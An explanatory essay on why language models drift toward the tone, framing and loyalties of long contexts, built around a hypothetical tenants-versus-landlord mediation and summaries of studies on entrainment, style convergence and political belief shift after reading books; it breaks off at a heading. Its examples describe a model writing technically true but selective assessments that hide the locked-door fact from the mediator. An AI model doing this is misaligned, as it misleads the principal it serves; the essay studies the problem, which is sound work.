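# Why language models take on the tone, framing and loyalties of long contexts, and whether ethnographers' remedies help

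## What does it mean for a language model to lose critical distance?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Such models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. In a long task, a model may process hundreds of pages from one source before it writes anything. Those pages can change what the model writes, and sometimes it picks up the source's tone, adopts its framing of the subject, or favours the people in it.

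Critical distance is the ability to report and judge material by standards that do not come from the material. Ethnographers, who live among the people they study, also risk losing it. One form of this loss is over-rapport, a closeness that stops a fieldworker from asking or seeing certain things. Drift is a broader term for any change that accumulated context causes in a model's behaviour, measured against the same model without that context. A model that grows terser over a long session has drifted, but it has lost critical distance only if it now judges the material by the material's own standards.

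### How a model produces text

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, picks one in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, after "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Because the pick is partly random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

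The context is all the text a model can draw on when it produces the next token: instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. It includes the model's own earlier answers, so if the first paragraph is slanted, the model bases the next one partly on it. The context window is the most text the context can hold, up to a million tokens in the models that Anthropic's *Context windows* describes. Many applications begin the context with a system prompt, a hidden text that, according to UVA RC's *Terminology* (a University of Virginia glossary), sets the tone, role and limits for the whole conversation.

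Attention heads carry information from earlier text to the current position. For each token, a head calculates a query (what to look for), a key (what queries are matched against) and a value (the information to pass on). The better a query matches an earlier key, the more of that token's value the head adds at the current position. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that some heads specialise in copying earlier tokens. As the model reads, it computes numbers called activations, which change with every context. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Reading three hundred pages therefore does not change the model itself, and a new conversation starts without their influence unless the application carries notes over.

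In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue, which it can do well only by modelling the people who wrote them or appear in them. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues until it gives the kind of replies they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the result as a character, the Assistant persona, which post-training selects and refines from the many characters a model can simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it gives a reason to look for drift, because a model that can answer as a neutral assistant can also continue a tenant's letter as the tenant would.

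### Register, framing and loyalty

In a hypothetical case, a mediator paid by both sides of a dispute between the tenants of a block of flats and their landlord asks a model for a neutral assessment. The mediator gives it 300 pages of letters and minutes from the tenants' association, or about 120,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. The heating failed on 6 January and came back on 25 January. In March the landlord raised the rent by 9%, and 31 households refuse to pay the increase. In its letters, the association blames the landlord for the 19 days without heating. But its secretary noted in the minutes of 14 January that the landlord's contractor had come twice and found the boiler room locked, and that the association's chair had the key.

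An assessment written with critical distance might read: "The heating was off for nineteen days. The association holds the landlord responsible. According to its own minutes, the contractor came twice and could not get in because the association's chair had the key. The parties also disagree about whether tenants may withhold the rent increase."

A text's register is its vocabulary, tone, formality, length and degree of hedging. If only the register changes, the model writes something like: "Nineteen days of stone-cold radiators! The association puts it down to the landlord. Mind you, his man did turn up twice and couldn't get in, because the chair had the key. And then there's the rent rise: can people hold it back or can't they?" The passage sounds like the association's newsletter, but it keeps every fact and both points of dispute.

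Framing is what a text treats as the question, the relevant facts and the normal case. A change of framing can be hard to notice in sober prose such as this: "The question is whether the landlord restored the heating within a reasonable time. Since the contractor twice failed to gain access, nineteen days was reasonable, and the landlord owes no compensation." Although the model decides against the tenants, it has accepted the association's presentation of the dispute as a case about the landlord's conduct and left out the withheld rent.

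Loyalty here means whose interests an answer serves when the parties' interests differ. Suppose the model writes: "Two matters divide the parties: the time the landlord took to restore the heating, and the tenants' refusal to pay the increase. The heating was off for nineteen days. The association's letters mention no obstacle to an earlier repair." The tone is neutral, and it covers both matters. The last sentence is true, because the locked door comes up in the minutes and not in the letters, but a mediator who relied on this text would never learn about the key.

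Whether such an answer is disloyal depends on whom the model works for. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, "principals" are those on whose behalf Claude acts. Claude should weigh the interests of others, such as the other party in a negotiation, but not represent them. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of its own rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Under either scheme, writing a document that ends up in the context does not make someone a principal. In the tenants' case, the principal is the mediator. If the association had asked the model for help with its next letter, the model's job would have been to take the association's side.

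The boundaries between tone, framing and loyalty are not always clear. If the association calls the nineteen days "the freeze-out" and the model repeats the phrase, it also repeats the suggestion that the landlord did it on purpose. Anthropic asks its models to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones on political topics for much the same reason, and it counts selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to deceive.

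Still, experiments have found the parts changing separately. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, examined how long coding sessions affect a model's register. In a fresh chat a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might simply name Python as its favourite language. On nearly all the models, answers to factual control questions hardly changed. A model's stated views and its actions can also shift by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on political issues before and after reading, and also gave them tasks in which each choice of action implied a position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, shifted on 13.0% of the stated positions and 25.6% of the actions, so asking only for its opinions would have understated the change.

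### Four things that look like lost distance

A model may write like the association because someone told it to. If the mediator asks for the tenants' case in the tenants' own voice, a partisan page is the correct result, and both mediator and model treat it as a performance. The requested voice becomes drift if it carries over into the model's answer to the next plain question. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked activations in simulated conversations, found that requests to take on a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant persona. Bounded tasks and technical explanations kept models in that persona. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, writing help as a whole did too.

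A model may also move toward the association's view because the evidence supports it. The model has no information about this boiler before it reads the file. If the letters include dated temperature readings from thirty flats, it should conclude that the flats were cold, and an assessment that stayed halfway between the parties on that point would be a bad one. A model that ends up closer to the association has therefore not necessarily lost critical distance. The test is whether it moved as far as the facts warrant, given that all 300 pages come from one side.

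Forgetting an instruction is different from losing critical distance. The word "neutral" is at the top of the context, 120,000 tokens before the answer, and the model may no longer act on it. It is then likely to drop other instructions too, such as a page limit, which have nothing to do with either party. Repeating the instruction after the file, directly before the answer, is a quick way to check for forgetting. But a model can also break an instruction placed there, for another reason. Ding and colleagues placed a format instruction after the coding session, asking for a single command with no introduction. Four Anthropic models broke it more often after real sessions than after meaningless text, which distance from the instruction cannot explain. The finding holds mainly for older models; newer ones often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

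Finally, models' accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, which Anthropic calls "context rot". Barolo explains that material at the beginning and end of a context tends to get more attention than material in the middle, so a model may miss the minutes of 14 January merely because they are on page 160. Over many answers, such errors should hurt the landlord about as often as the tenants, provided the damaging facts for each side lie equally deep in the file. A single missing fact in one assessment therefore doesn't show that the model has taken a side.

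### The comparison that separates them

A researcher can tell these cases apart by asking the same model the same question under four conditions: with the material, without it, with filler of equal length, and with the same facts told in another voice. Geng and colleagues write a belief shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), the probabilities of answer y to question x with an empty context and after context c. Each condition uses a different c. Each also needs many runs, because a single answer is only one draw from the probabilities being compared.

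In the tenants' case, a model without the file would have no account of the dispute to assess, so the tester puts the same one-page statement of agreed facts into all four versions. The tester also keeps the instruction to be neutral the same in all four, so differences between them can't be due to a requested style.

The difference between the model's assessment with the file and without it is the total drift. A before-and-after test measures only this total, which combines the effects of new facts, the association's voice and length. Comparing filler with no file isolates the effect of length. If 300 pages of meaningless text make the model ignore the word "neutral" or get dates wrong, the association's prose is not the cause. Comparing the file with the filler shows what meaningful content adds. The last version is the file rewritten as a surveyor's report that keeps every date, reading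 and locked door, and possibly rewritten again in the voice of the landlord's solicitor. If the assessment stays the same across these versions, it rests on the facts, but if it favours whoever is telling the story, the model has lost critical distance.

| Cause | File compared with no file | Filler compared with no file | Original compared with retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost distance | Answer moves towards the association | No such move | Answer follows the teller |
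| Justified updating | Answer moves as far as the facts warrant | No move | Answer stays the same |
| Forgotten instruction | Instruction fails | Instruction fails too | Instruction fails in both |
| General loss of accuracy | More errors, favouring neither side | More errors too | Similar errors in both |

Real results will often be mixtures of these rows, and the comparisons have limits. Ding and colleagues used "lorem ipsum"-style filler that matched the real session in characters and turns, and asked their questions in copies of the session, which they then discarded, to avoid disturbing the original. They found that shuffled sessions, and sessions from unrelated projects, shifted the register about as much as the original did. A difference between the real session and filler therefore shows that real content matters, but not that this particular content does. To attribute a change to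 the association's letters, the tester would add a comparison with 300 pages of minutes from, say, a gardening club.

The retelling is the hardest version to make, and Geng and colleagues approached the same problem differently. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, and in a separate version gave the models only those sentences. The shifts largely persisted after the blanking, so they conclude that broad framing drives the change more than specific information does. Their figures only partly support this. With conservative texts, Grok 4 (from the company xAI) shifted on 90% of items after the full text, 83% to 90% with the relevant sentences blanked out, and 77% to 90% with only those sentences. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been nearly enough to produce the full effect. The test covered only six texts and ten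 topics, and similarity of meaning is a rough way to find the sentences that contain the evidence.

A retelling also can't restore what the source left out. If the association never filed the landlord's replies, the surveyor's version lacks them too, and the model may give the same lopsided answer to both versions. Detecting this requires documents from outside the file, or at least a note in the assessment that only one side supplied the papers.

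The tester also needs separate ways to score register, framing and loyalty in the answers. For register, Ding and colleagues counted features such as hedges, expressive phrases and length, and also had other language models grade the replies. In their larger set of sessions, the graders disagreed on whether the average shift was towards or away from the assistant's usual manner, which is a reason to keep the counts. For framing, the tester can list the questions raised in each assessment. For loyalty, the tester can list in advance the facts that damage each party, including the key, and count those the answers leave out.

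## Do models copy the wording and tone of what they read, and by what mechanism?

Linguists have found that people in conversation tend to move towards the style of whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. They call this linguistic convergence, and they measured it by counting features of register such as the length of a turn, its pronouns and the names it repeats. A model that converges on its source has changed its register but may still judge the material well. However, convergence is easy to measure, and its mechanism could also contribute to changes in framing and loyalty.

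### Matching a partner's style

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) had models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from three English collections: everyday dialogues by language learners, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. Each model received the first five turns and an instruction to continue the conversation. It then wrote every second turn from turn 6 on, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. The sixteen models were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version that had only gone through pre-training and an instruction-tuned version that had also learned in post-training to respond to requests.

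For turn length, and for nine classes of function words such as pronouns, articles and negations, the researchers calculated a style-matching score:

score = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the value in the reply and b is the value in the previous turn. If one turn has 20 words and the other has 30, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Turns of equal length score 1, and turns of 10 and 30 words score 0.5. The researchers also measured how many proper nouns the reply shared with the previous turn, and what fraction of the reply's words were new.

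Any two English turns share some words, so a high score means little by itself. The researchers therefore also scored the human speaker's actual line in the same position and a line picked at random from another conversation in the collection. The table gives the share of the 48 combinations of model and collection in which the model converged significantly more than each of these lines.

| Measure | More than a random line | More than the human line |
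|---|---|---|
| Turn length | 81.25% | 62.5% |
| Shared proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Reuse of the previous turn's words | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Function words, by class | 37.5% to 87.5% | 10.4% to 56.25% |

Models thus nearly always adapted to the conversation, and often more than a person would. Instruction tuning mostly reduced the excess. In the everyday dialogues, about 76% of the words in a human reply had not appeared in the previous turn, compared with 68% for the base version of the largest Llama model and 73% for its tuned version. The largest tuned Gemma model matched the human figure. However, the tuned models repeated more proper nouns. Human replies shared 1.5% of them with the previous turn, compared with 1.7% for the base Llama model, 3.9% for the tuned one and 6.7% for the tuned Gemma model. Larger models tended to adapt a little less, but that trend was not statistically significant.

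Some of this apparent convergence occurs without adaptation. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers (words such as "some" and "all") than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of previous turns contained a quantifier, so the model matched most of them by leaving quantifiers out. The length results are also questionable, partly because the researchers capped replies at 40 tokens. Their tables also give each of the sixteen models the same length score for film scripts as for radio interviews, which is probably a copying error.

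The dialogues were also short, at about 100 words for a film conversation, 130 for an everyday one and 850 for a radio interview (average number of turns multiplied by average turn length). The tenants' file runs to 120,000 tokens. These results therefore show that models pick up style quickly, but not how 300 pages would affect them.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that deals with the quantifier problem, and applied it to real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For a feature t, such as a negation, the convergence of speaker B towards speaker A is

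Conv(B → A, t) = P(B's reply has t, given that A's turn has t) − P(B's reply has t)

If a model uses a negation in 40% of all its replies but in 61% of its replies to messages that contain one, its score is the difference, 0.21. ChatGPT scored about that on negations in English. A model that never uses a feature scores zero on it. Averaged over all function words, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035. On common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. The users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other.

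The noun figure probably overstates the copying of style, since an answer to a question about boilers will almost always use the word "boiler". Function words are better evidence because they depend less on the topic. ChatGPT's convergence on function words was about double the human rate but small in absolute terms. The transcripts cover conversations of two to ten exchanges with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models.

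### The assistant's own tone

Post-training also gives models a style of their own, which works against convergence. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails written by people and by models. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the human ones varied far more and included curt and dismissive messages. When models rewrote human emails, they shifted the tone towards their usual one, so they do not simply copy the tone of a draft.

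Models can reuse a text's wording while still writing in this standard manner. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that models' replies to people seeking empathy tended to open by paraphrasing what the person had written and validating their feelings. But the replies followed a fixed pattern, and one short template fitted 88.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), models' summaries followed the order of the source document more closely than human summaries did, and they seemed to favour repeating its subject terms.

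In the tenants' case, a model's assessment might adopt the association's terms and present the events in the order of its letters, yet still sound like a polite report. A reader who checks only for a partisan tone would miss the borrowed terms and order. Order is also part of framing, because whatever comes first in a text tends to look like the main question.

How closely a model matches tone depends on its training. *PersonaFactory* (2026) further trained models on conversations written in the styles of many different personas. These models matched users' formality and use of emoji far more closely than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did. In a separate test, adding a style description made models worse at following simple rules unrelated to style, such as a limit of three sentences. Compliance fell from 86% to 58%, and was still only 66% when the rules came last and explicitly overrode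 the style.

### How a word in the context becomes more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a model is more likely to produce a word that has already appeared in its context, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. They named this simple form of copying contextual entrainment.

To measure this effect, the researchers gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "Greece is located on the continent of" and recorded the probability of each possible next token. They then recorded the probabilities again after putting one of four things in front of the sentence, which were a true statement on the same subject ("Japan is in Asia"), a true statement on another subject, a false statement ("Japan is in Africa") or a single random word. In every case the word from the added text became more likely as an answer. Even "Promotion" became a more likely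 answer to a question about the colour of mangoes when it was placed before the question. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write this as a change in log-probability:

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

In this formula, w is the word, c the added context, q the query, and π the probability the model assigns. If the context raises the probability of "Asia" a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the change is ln 0.01 − ln 0.0001, or about 4.6. A tenfold rise gives 2.3. Niu and colleagues found that words with a starting probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 could become 10 to 100 times as likely.

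Most such words remain unlikely after the rise, because even a hundredfold increase takes a probability of 0.00001 only to 0.001. The effect matters most for words that already fit. Suppose the model is about to refer to the nineteen days without heating, and "freeze-out" would have a 1% chance if the letters had not used it. A tenfold rise takes that to roughly 10%. An assessment that mentions the period a dozen times would then probably use the word at least once, after which the model's own text also contains it.

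Researchers already knew of a more exact kind of copying than entrainment, which is done by induction heads. These attention heads attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make it more likely to come next. If "boiler room" has appeared once, they make "room" more likely the next time the model writes "boiler". Entrainment can make "room" more likely even when "boiler" does not come just before it.

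Models can also copy meaning without copying exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy the meaning of whole words, separate from the heads that copy individual tokens. Switching off the meaning-copying heads damaged models' ability to translate and name synonyms, but left word-for-word copying intact. Switching off the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. In one example, Llama 2 7B kept a sentence's "opalescent light" but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". So a model that avoids a source's exact words may still be reproducing its content through the meaning-copying heads.

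### From words to sentences

Niu and colleagues looked at single tokens, but an assessment consists of sentences. Liu and Chu therefore measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes once it has appeared in the context. They averaged the change over its n tokens:

E = (1/n) Σ [log π(cᵢ | c, q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log π(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁)]

Here cᵢ is the i-th token of the context sentence. If the context is "Paris is part of France" and the query is "Which country is Tokyo in?", the formula gives the average gain for the tokens of the context sentence as an answer to the question about Tokyo. Liu and Chu tested 26 models from seven families on factual questions and on items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on social, political and ethical topics. They found sentence-level entrainment in both, including with false statements.

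The effect also changed the answers that models gave freely. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of the factual questions correctly without context. A true but irrelevant statement lowered this to 44.7%, and a false one to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version fell from 79.2% to 73.0% with the true statement and 55.3% with the false one. The false statements concerned what the question asked about ("Tokyo is part of France"), so some of those errors may come from the model accepting the statement as a premise rather than from copying.

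For survey statements, entrainment weakened as models grew. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the average gain fell from 3.91 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. This means that putting a sentence in the context made its tokens about 50 times as likely in the small model and still about 29 times as likely in the large one. For false factual statements, entrainment was slightly stronger in larger models.

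Liu and Chu also measured what they call distraction, the change in the probability of a response that does not appear in the context, and found that it grew with model size. In the same Qwen3 models, an opinion statement about one topic raised the log-probability of a supporting answer on a different topic by 0.06 per token in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. For responses that neither appeared in the context nor answered the question, the gain was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of each family and roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu interpret this as a sign that larger models are better at extracting topic or style from a text and applying it to new sentences. Their experiment did not test this directly, but if they are right, counting phrases copied from the source will miss more of its influence in a large model than in a small one.

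The effect of model size also depends on what is in the context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied older models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and measured changes in logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. The boost to a false answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Larger models were therefore better at resisting falsehoods but worse at ignoring random words. The fall for false answers contradicts the slight rise that Liu and Chu found, perhaps because the studies used different models and one scored single tokens while the other scored sentences.

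### Switching off the heads

To find which attention heads cause entrainment, Niu and colleagues attached a trainable switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning a switch off sets that head's output to zero. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, training turned off 36 heads, or 3.5%. Across fifteen kinds of factual relation, the share ranged from 2.9% to 10.7%.

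When a distracting statement came before a question about capitals, the wrong city ranked about 38th on average among the model's possible next tokens. Turning off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, compared with 1,757th when there was no distracting statement. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about three percentage points, so the model could evidently still use its context for other purposes.

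The searches for different relations selected different heads, and Niu and colleagues concluded that each relation has its own set. That would make the heads hard to use as a remedy, since a 300-page file contains all kinds of relations. Liu and Chu found more overlap. They ran a search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches had selected, which came to 2% to 4% of all heads. Turning these off cut average entrainment in six models from 2.02 to 1.11, so that a repeated sentence's tokens became about 3 times as likely instead of 7.5 times. Turning off the set found for each relation almost eliminated entrainment, reducing it to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. Turning off the same number of random heads left entrainment at 2.01.

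Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested whether attention heads are specific to one relation or general. In Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for the heads involved in each of 19 relations, such as countries and their capitals or objects and their colours, and selected 80 per relation. They then turned off the heads selected for one relation while asking about another. Turning off purely specific heads would have little effect on other relations, while turning off fully general ones would affect all relations equally.

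Entrainment seems to depend on a common core of heads, with additions for particular relations. A set of heads found by searching one relation worked best on that relation, somewhat less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. But when Zheng and Shi searched all the relations together, 75 of the 80 heads they found had also turned up in at least one of the separate searches. This general set worked slightly better on average than the specific ones and did less damage to ordinary factual answers. Heads that the separate searches had rarely selected had almost no effect.

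Turning off the general set restored 146% of the preference for the correct answer that the distracting statement had taken away, so the model favoured that answer more strongly than it had without any distraction. Zheng and Shi used fixed sentence patterns with one-token answers, and counted only the roughly three quarters of cases in which the distraction had clearly done harm. They repeated the main experiments on two other models of similar size, but their results don't show what turning off the same set would do to a long report based on letters and minutes.

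### Why copying explains only part of tone, and less of opinion

None of the entrainment experiments measured tone, so any link between entrainment and tone is an inference. The inference is reasonable for vocabulary, because much of a text's tone lies in its choice of words, and entrainment makes the source's words more likely wherever they fit. Instruction tuning weakens entrainment on factual questions and also reduces the reuse of ordinary words in dialogue, as one would expect if entrainment and word reuse had a common cause.

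Raising the probability of words already present does not directly explain other parts of tone, such as why a model matches the length of a turn or leaves out hedges when the source has none. Models also treat speakers differently. Blevins and colleagues compared a model's first line with every earlier turn and found that it generally resembled the lines of the speaker whose part the model had taken over more than those of the other speaker. The same was true of the human lines. A mechanism that favoured every earlier word equally, whoever had written it, would not produce this pattern.

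Blevins and colleagues suspect that pre-training is the cause. Many training documents have a single author, so a model predicts them better if it continues the style already in the text. This would explain why models copy length, hedging and sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and it is compatible with a model keeping two speakers' styles separate. It may also make a long file from one source a difficult case. The tenants' letters supply 300 pages in one voice, while the model has only its training as an assistant and a short instruction, with no earlier assessment of its own to stay consistent with.

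The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied support the same conclusion. Entrainment could explain why a model picks Python as its favourite language after such a session, but not why it names a favourite at all.

Reading a statement on one topic can also change the opinion a model gives on another. In Liu and Chu's survey test, a model might read a statement by someone who would rather not have immigrants as neighbours, then answer a question about how important family is in life. Such statements changed answers even though they contained no view on the question that the model could copy. When a model's original answer had leaned towards the opposing position, it kept that position only 55% of the time after reading a supporting statement on another topic.

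Some of these changes are noise. Even with its own earlier answer as the context, the model kept an opposing position only 79% of the time. The researchers also classified the answers automatically, by their similarity to a supporting and an opposing statement, and this method can easily misclassify a vague answer. Still, the drop from 79% to 55% is too large to ignore.

Copying could indirectly change the opinion a model expresses. A statement that begins "I would" or contains "not" makes those words more likely in the next answer, and in a short reply one such word can decide which opinion the model expresses. A researcher could test this by giving the answer options neutral labels, or by reversing the wording of the question so that the same words express the opposite view. If copying were the cause, the model would still favor the same words after the reversal, even though they now expressed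 the opposite view. If it kept to the same position instead, it would have to be using something it had learned about which opinions tend to go together.

Models can learn which opinions tend to go together in pre-training, from texts by people with all kinds of views. A page about neighbours is then evidence about its writer, and the model can answer a question about family as that sort of writer would. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a model can simulate many characters besides the Assistant persona. But Liu and Chu's results do not establish this explanation. In their tests, an opinion statement made opinion statements on both sides more likely, which suggests that models partly picked up the practice of giving opinions rather than a particular position. They also trained and tested their switches on factual relations, so their results do not show whether turning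 off the entrainment heads would restore the original opinions.

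## Does reading a long text change a model's opinions and framing?

In Liu and Chu's survey test, one opinion statement was enough to change a model's answer on another topic. A book contains thousands of statements, most of them from a single point of view. Geng and colleagues tested how a model's political answers change after it reads a book. They call such a change "belief shift", a term that describes what a model writes and does and does not imply that it holds beliefs as a person does.

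### Asking before and after

The experiment had three stages: a question, a task that filled the model's context with text, and the same question again.

The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter gun control. They measured behaviour by giving it tasks with software tools and having another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which position its choices implied. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to decide whether to admit a French business traveller who had no documents. It denied entry, and GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who favours open borders might also turn away someone without papers, so the model's actions are a rougher guide to its opinions than its answers.

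In some tasks, the researchers paired models from different developers that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. In a debate, each model argued its own side. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. After debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. After persuasion with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2%.

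The mediator's model only reads and faces no such opponent. To study that situation, Geng and colleagues used 51 survey questions on American politics and 14 texts. They classed seven texts as conservative, from Machiavelli's *The Prince* to the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, and seven as progressive, from Marx's *Capital* to a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders. They cut long texts off at 80,000 words. After reading, the model had to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". When it answered the survey again, its context held both the text and its own summary.

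In a research version of the task, the model received only a book's title. It searched the web for material about the book, took notes and wrote up the main points.

### What changed after reading

The table gives the share of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Answers after reading | Answers after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
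| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Several of these figures do not match the researchers' results for each text. In those results, for example, GPT-5's answers after reading average 10.4%, and Grok's actions after reading average 32.5%.

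In every model, answers changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries in the context rather than the full text, partly for copyright reasons. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in length and in who chose the material, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

The averages combine books that had very different effects. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and 13.7% after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Its average was 34.2% for the conservative texts and 20.2% for the progressive ones. Claude's averages were 27.5% and 9.3%, and GPT-5's were 15.1% and 5.6%.

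All six models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text they had read. The researchers think conservative texts had more effect because the models started out mostly progressive and had more answers that could move to the right. GPT-5, for instance, initially chose the conservative option on only 21.6% of the questions.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models in multi-turn debates were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. This is compatible with conservative books changing more of a model's answers. A model that starts out progressive may agree more readily with a left-leaning user, whose views are close to its own answers, and still have more answers that a conservative book could change.

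Geng and colleagues also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. After the conservative texts, Grok's ratings moved away from its original side by 37 points on average. After the progressive texts, the average movement was about zero, even though a fifth of its either-or answers had flipped. Some of its conservative answers may have weakened while its progressive ones strengthened, and these changes would cancel out in the average. Many of the flips may also have been random.

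### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Even without reading anything in between, a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If it chooses one option with probability p each time, the chance that two independent answers differ is

P(different) = 2p(1 − p)

A model that picks the same side 90% of the time will contradict itself in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of answers to the same question, which is almost exactly Claude's figure after reading. A model that picks the same side 99% of the time will contradict itself in about 2% of pairs. Researchers have to ask each question at least twice without the books to know how much of the change came from reading them. Geng and colleagues report no such baseline.

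Their significance tests do not rule out noise, although Geng, describing the work in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), writes that they suggest the shifts are not noise. The tests compared the share of changed answers with zero, and a share cannot be negative, so any random flipping pushes it above zero. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random flips would go left about as often as right, and the models' answers moved towards whichever side the book was on.

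The research task can also serve as a rough baseline, because answers that change merely from being asked twice should change there too. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so nearly all of its larger change after reading must come from something other than being asked twice. Grok also shows a clear gap, changing 27.2% of its answers after reading and 10.8% after research. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the gap is between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points, which is weak evidence that reading had much effect on them.

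The same comparison casts doubt on the finding that Gemini's actions changed about twice as often as its answers. Its actions changed almost as often after research as after reading, so they may vary a lot from run to run. The results for *The Prince* raise a similar doubt. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok changed between 9.8% and 15.7% of their answers after reading it, although this sixteenth-century manual for rulers contains nothing about insurance cover for fertility treatment or the American minimum wage.

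Two experiments from 2026 measured ordinary variation properly, though neither used long political texts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, with ten runs for each item. In pilot runs without any earlier conversation, 95.9% of answers agreed with the model's majority verdict on the item. By the formula above, two answers to the same question would differ at most about 8% of the time. Compared with runs of this kind, a conversation in which 90% of the earlier verdicts went one way shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points. The shift was about twice as large for items on which a model's answers had already varied as for the others.

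Even text without meaning can change answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without this filler and 20 with it. If Δᵢ is the change in a model's accuracy on question i, their measure of instability over N questions is

INS = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

The formula ignores the sign of each change, so gains on some questions don't cancel out losses on others. Chance differences also raise the instability figure, so the researchers estimated their size by comparing batches of answers all from runs without filler, and subtracted the result. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points while its instability was 2.4%. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 0.1 points and 5.4%.

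Some of the change after a book could therefore come from having 80,000 words of any text in the context. Exam questions have correct answers, and opinions may be more or less stable than answers to those questions. The same design would work for political questions, with the model answering each one many times after no text, after filler and after the book. Nobody seems to have rerun the reading experiment on the models that have replaced those of 2025, with or without these controls.

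### Longer excerpts

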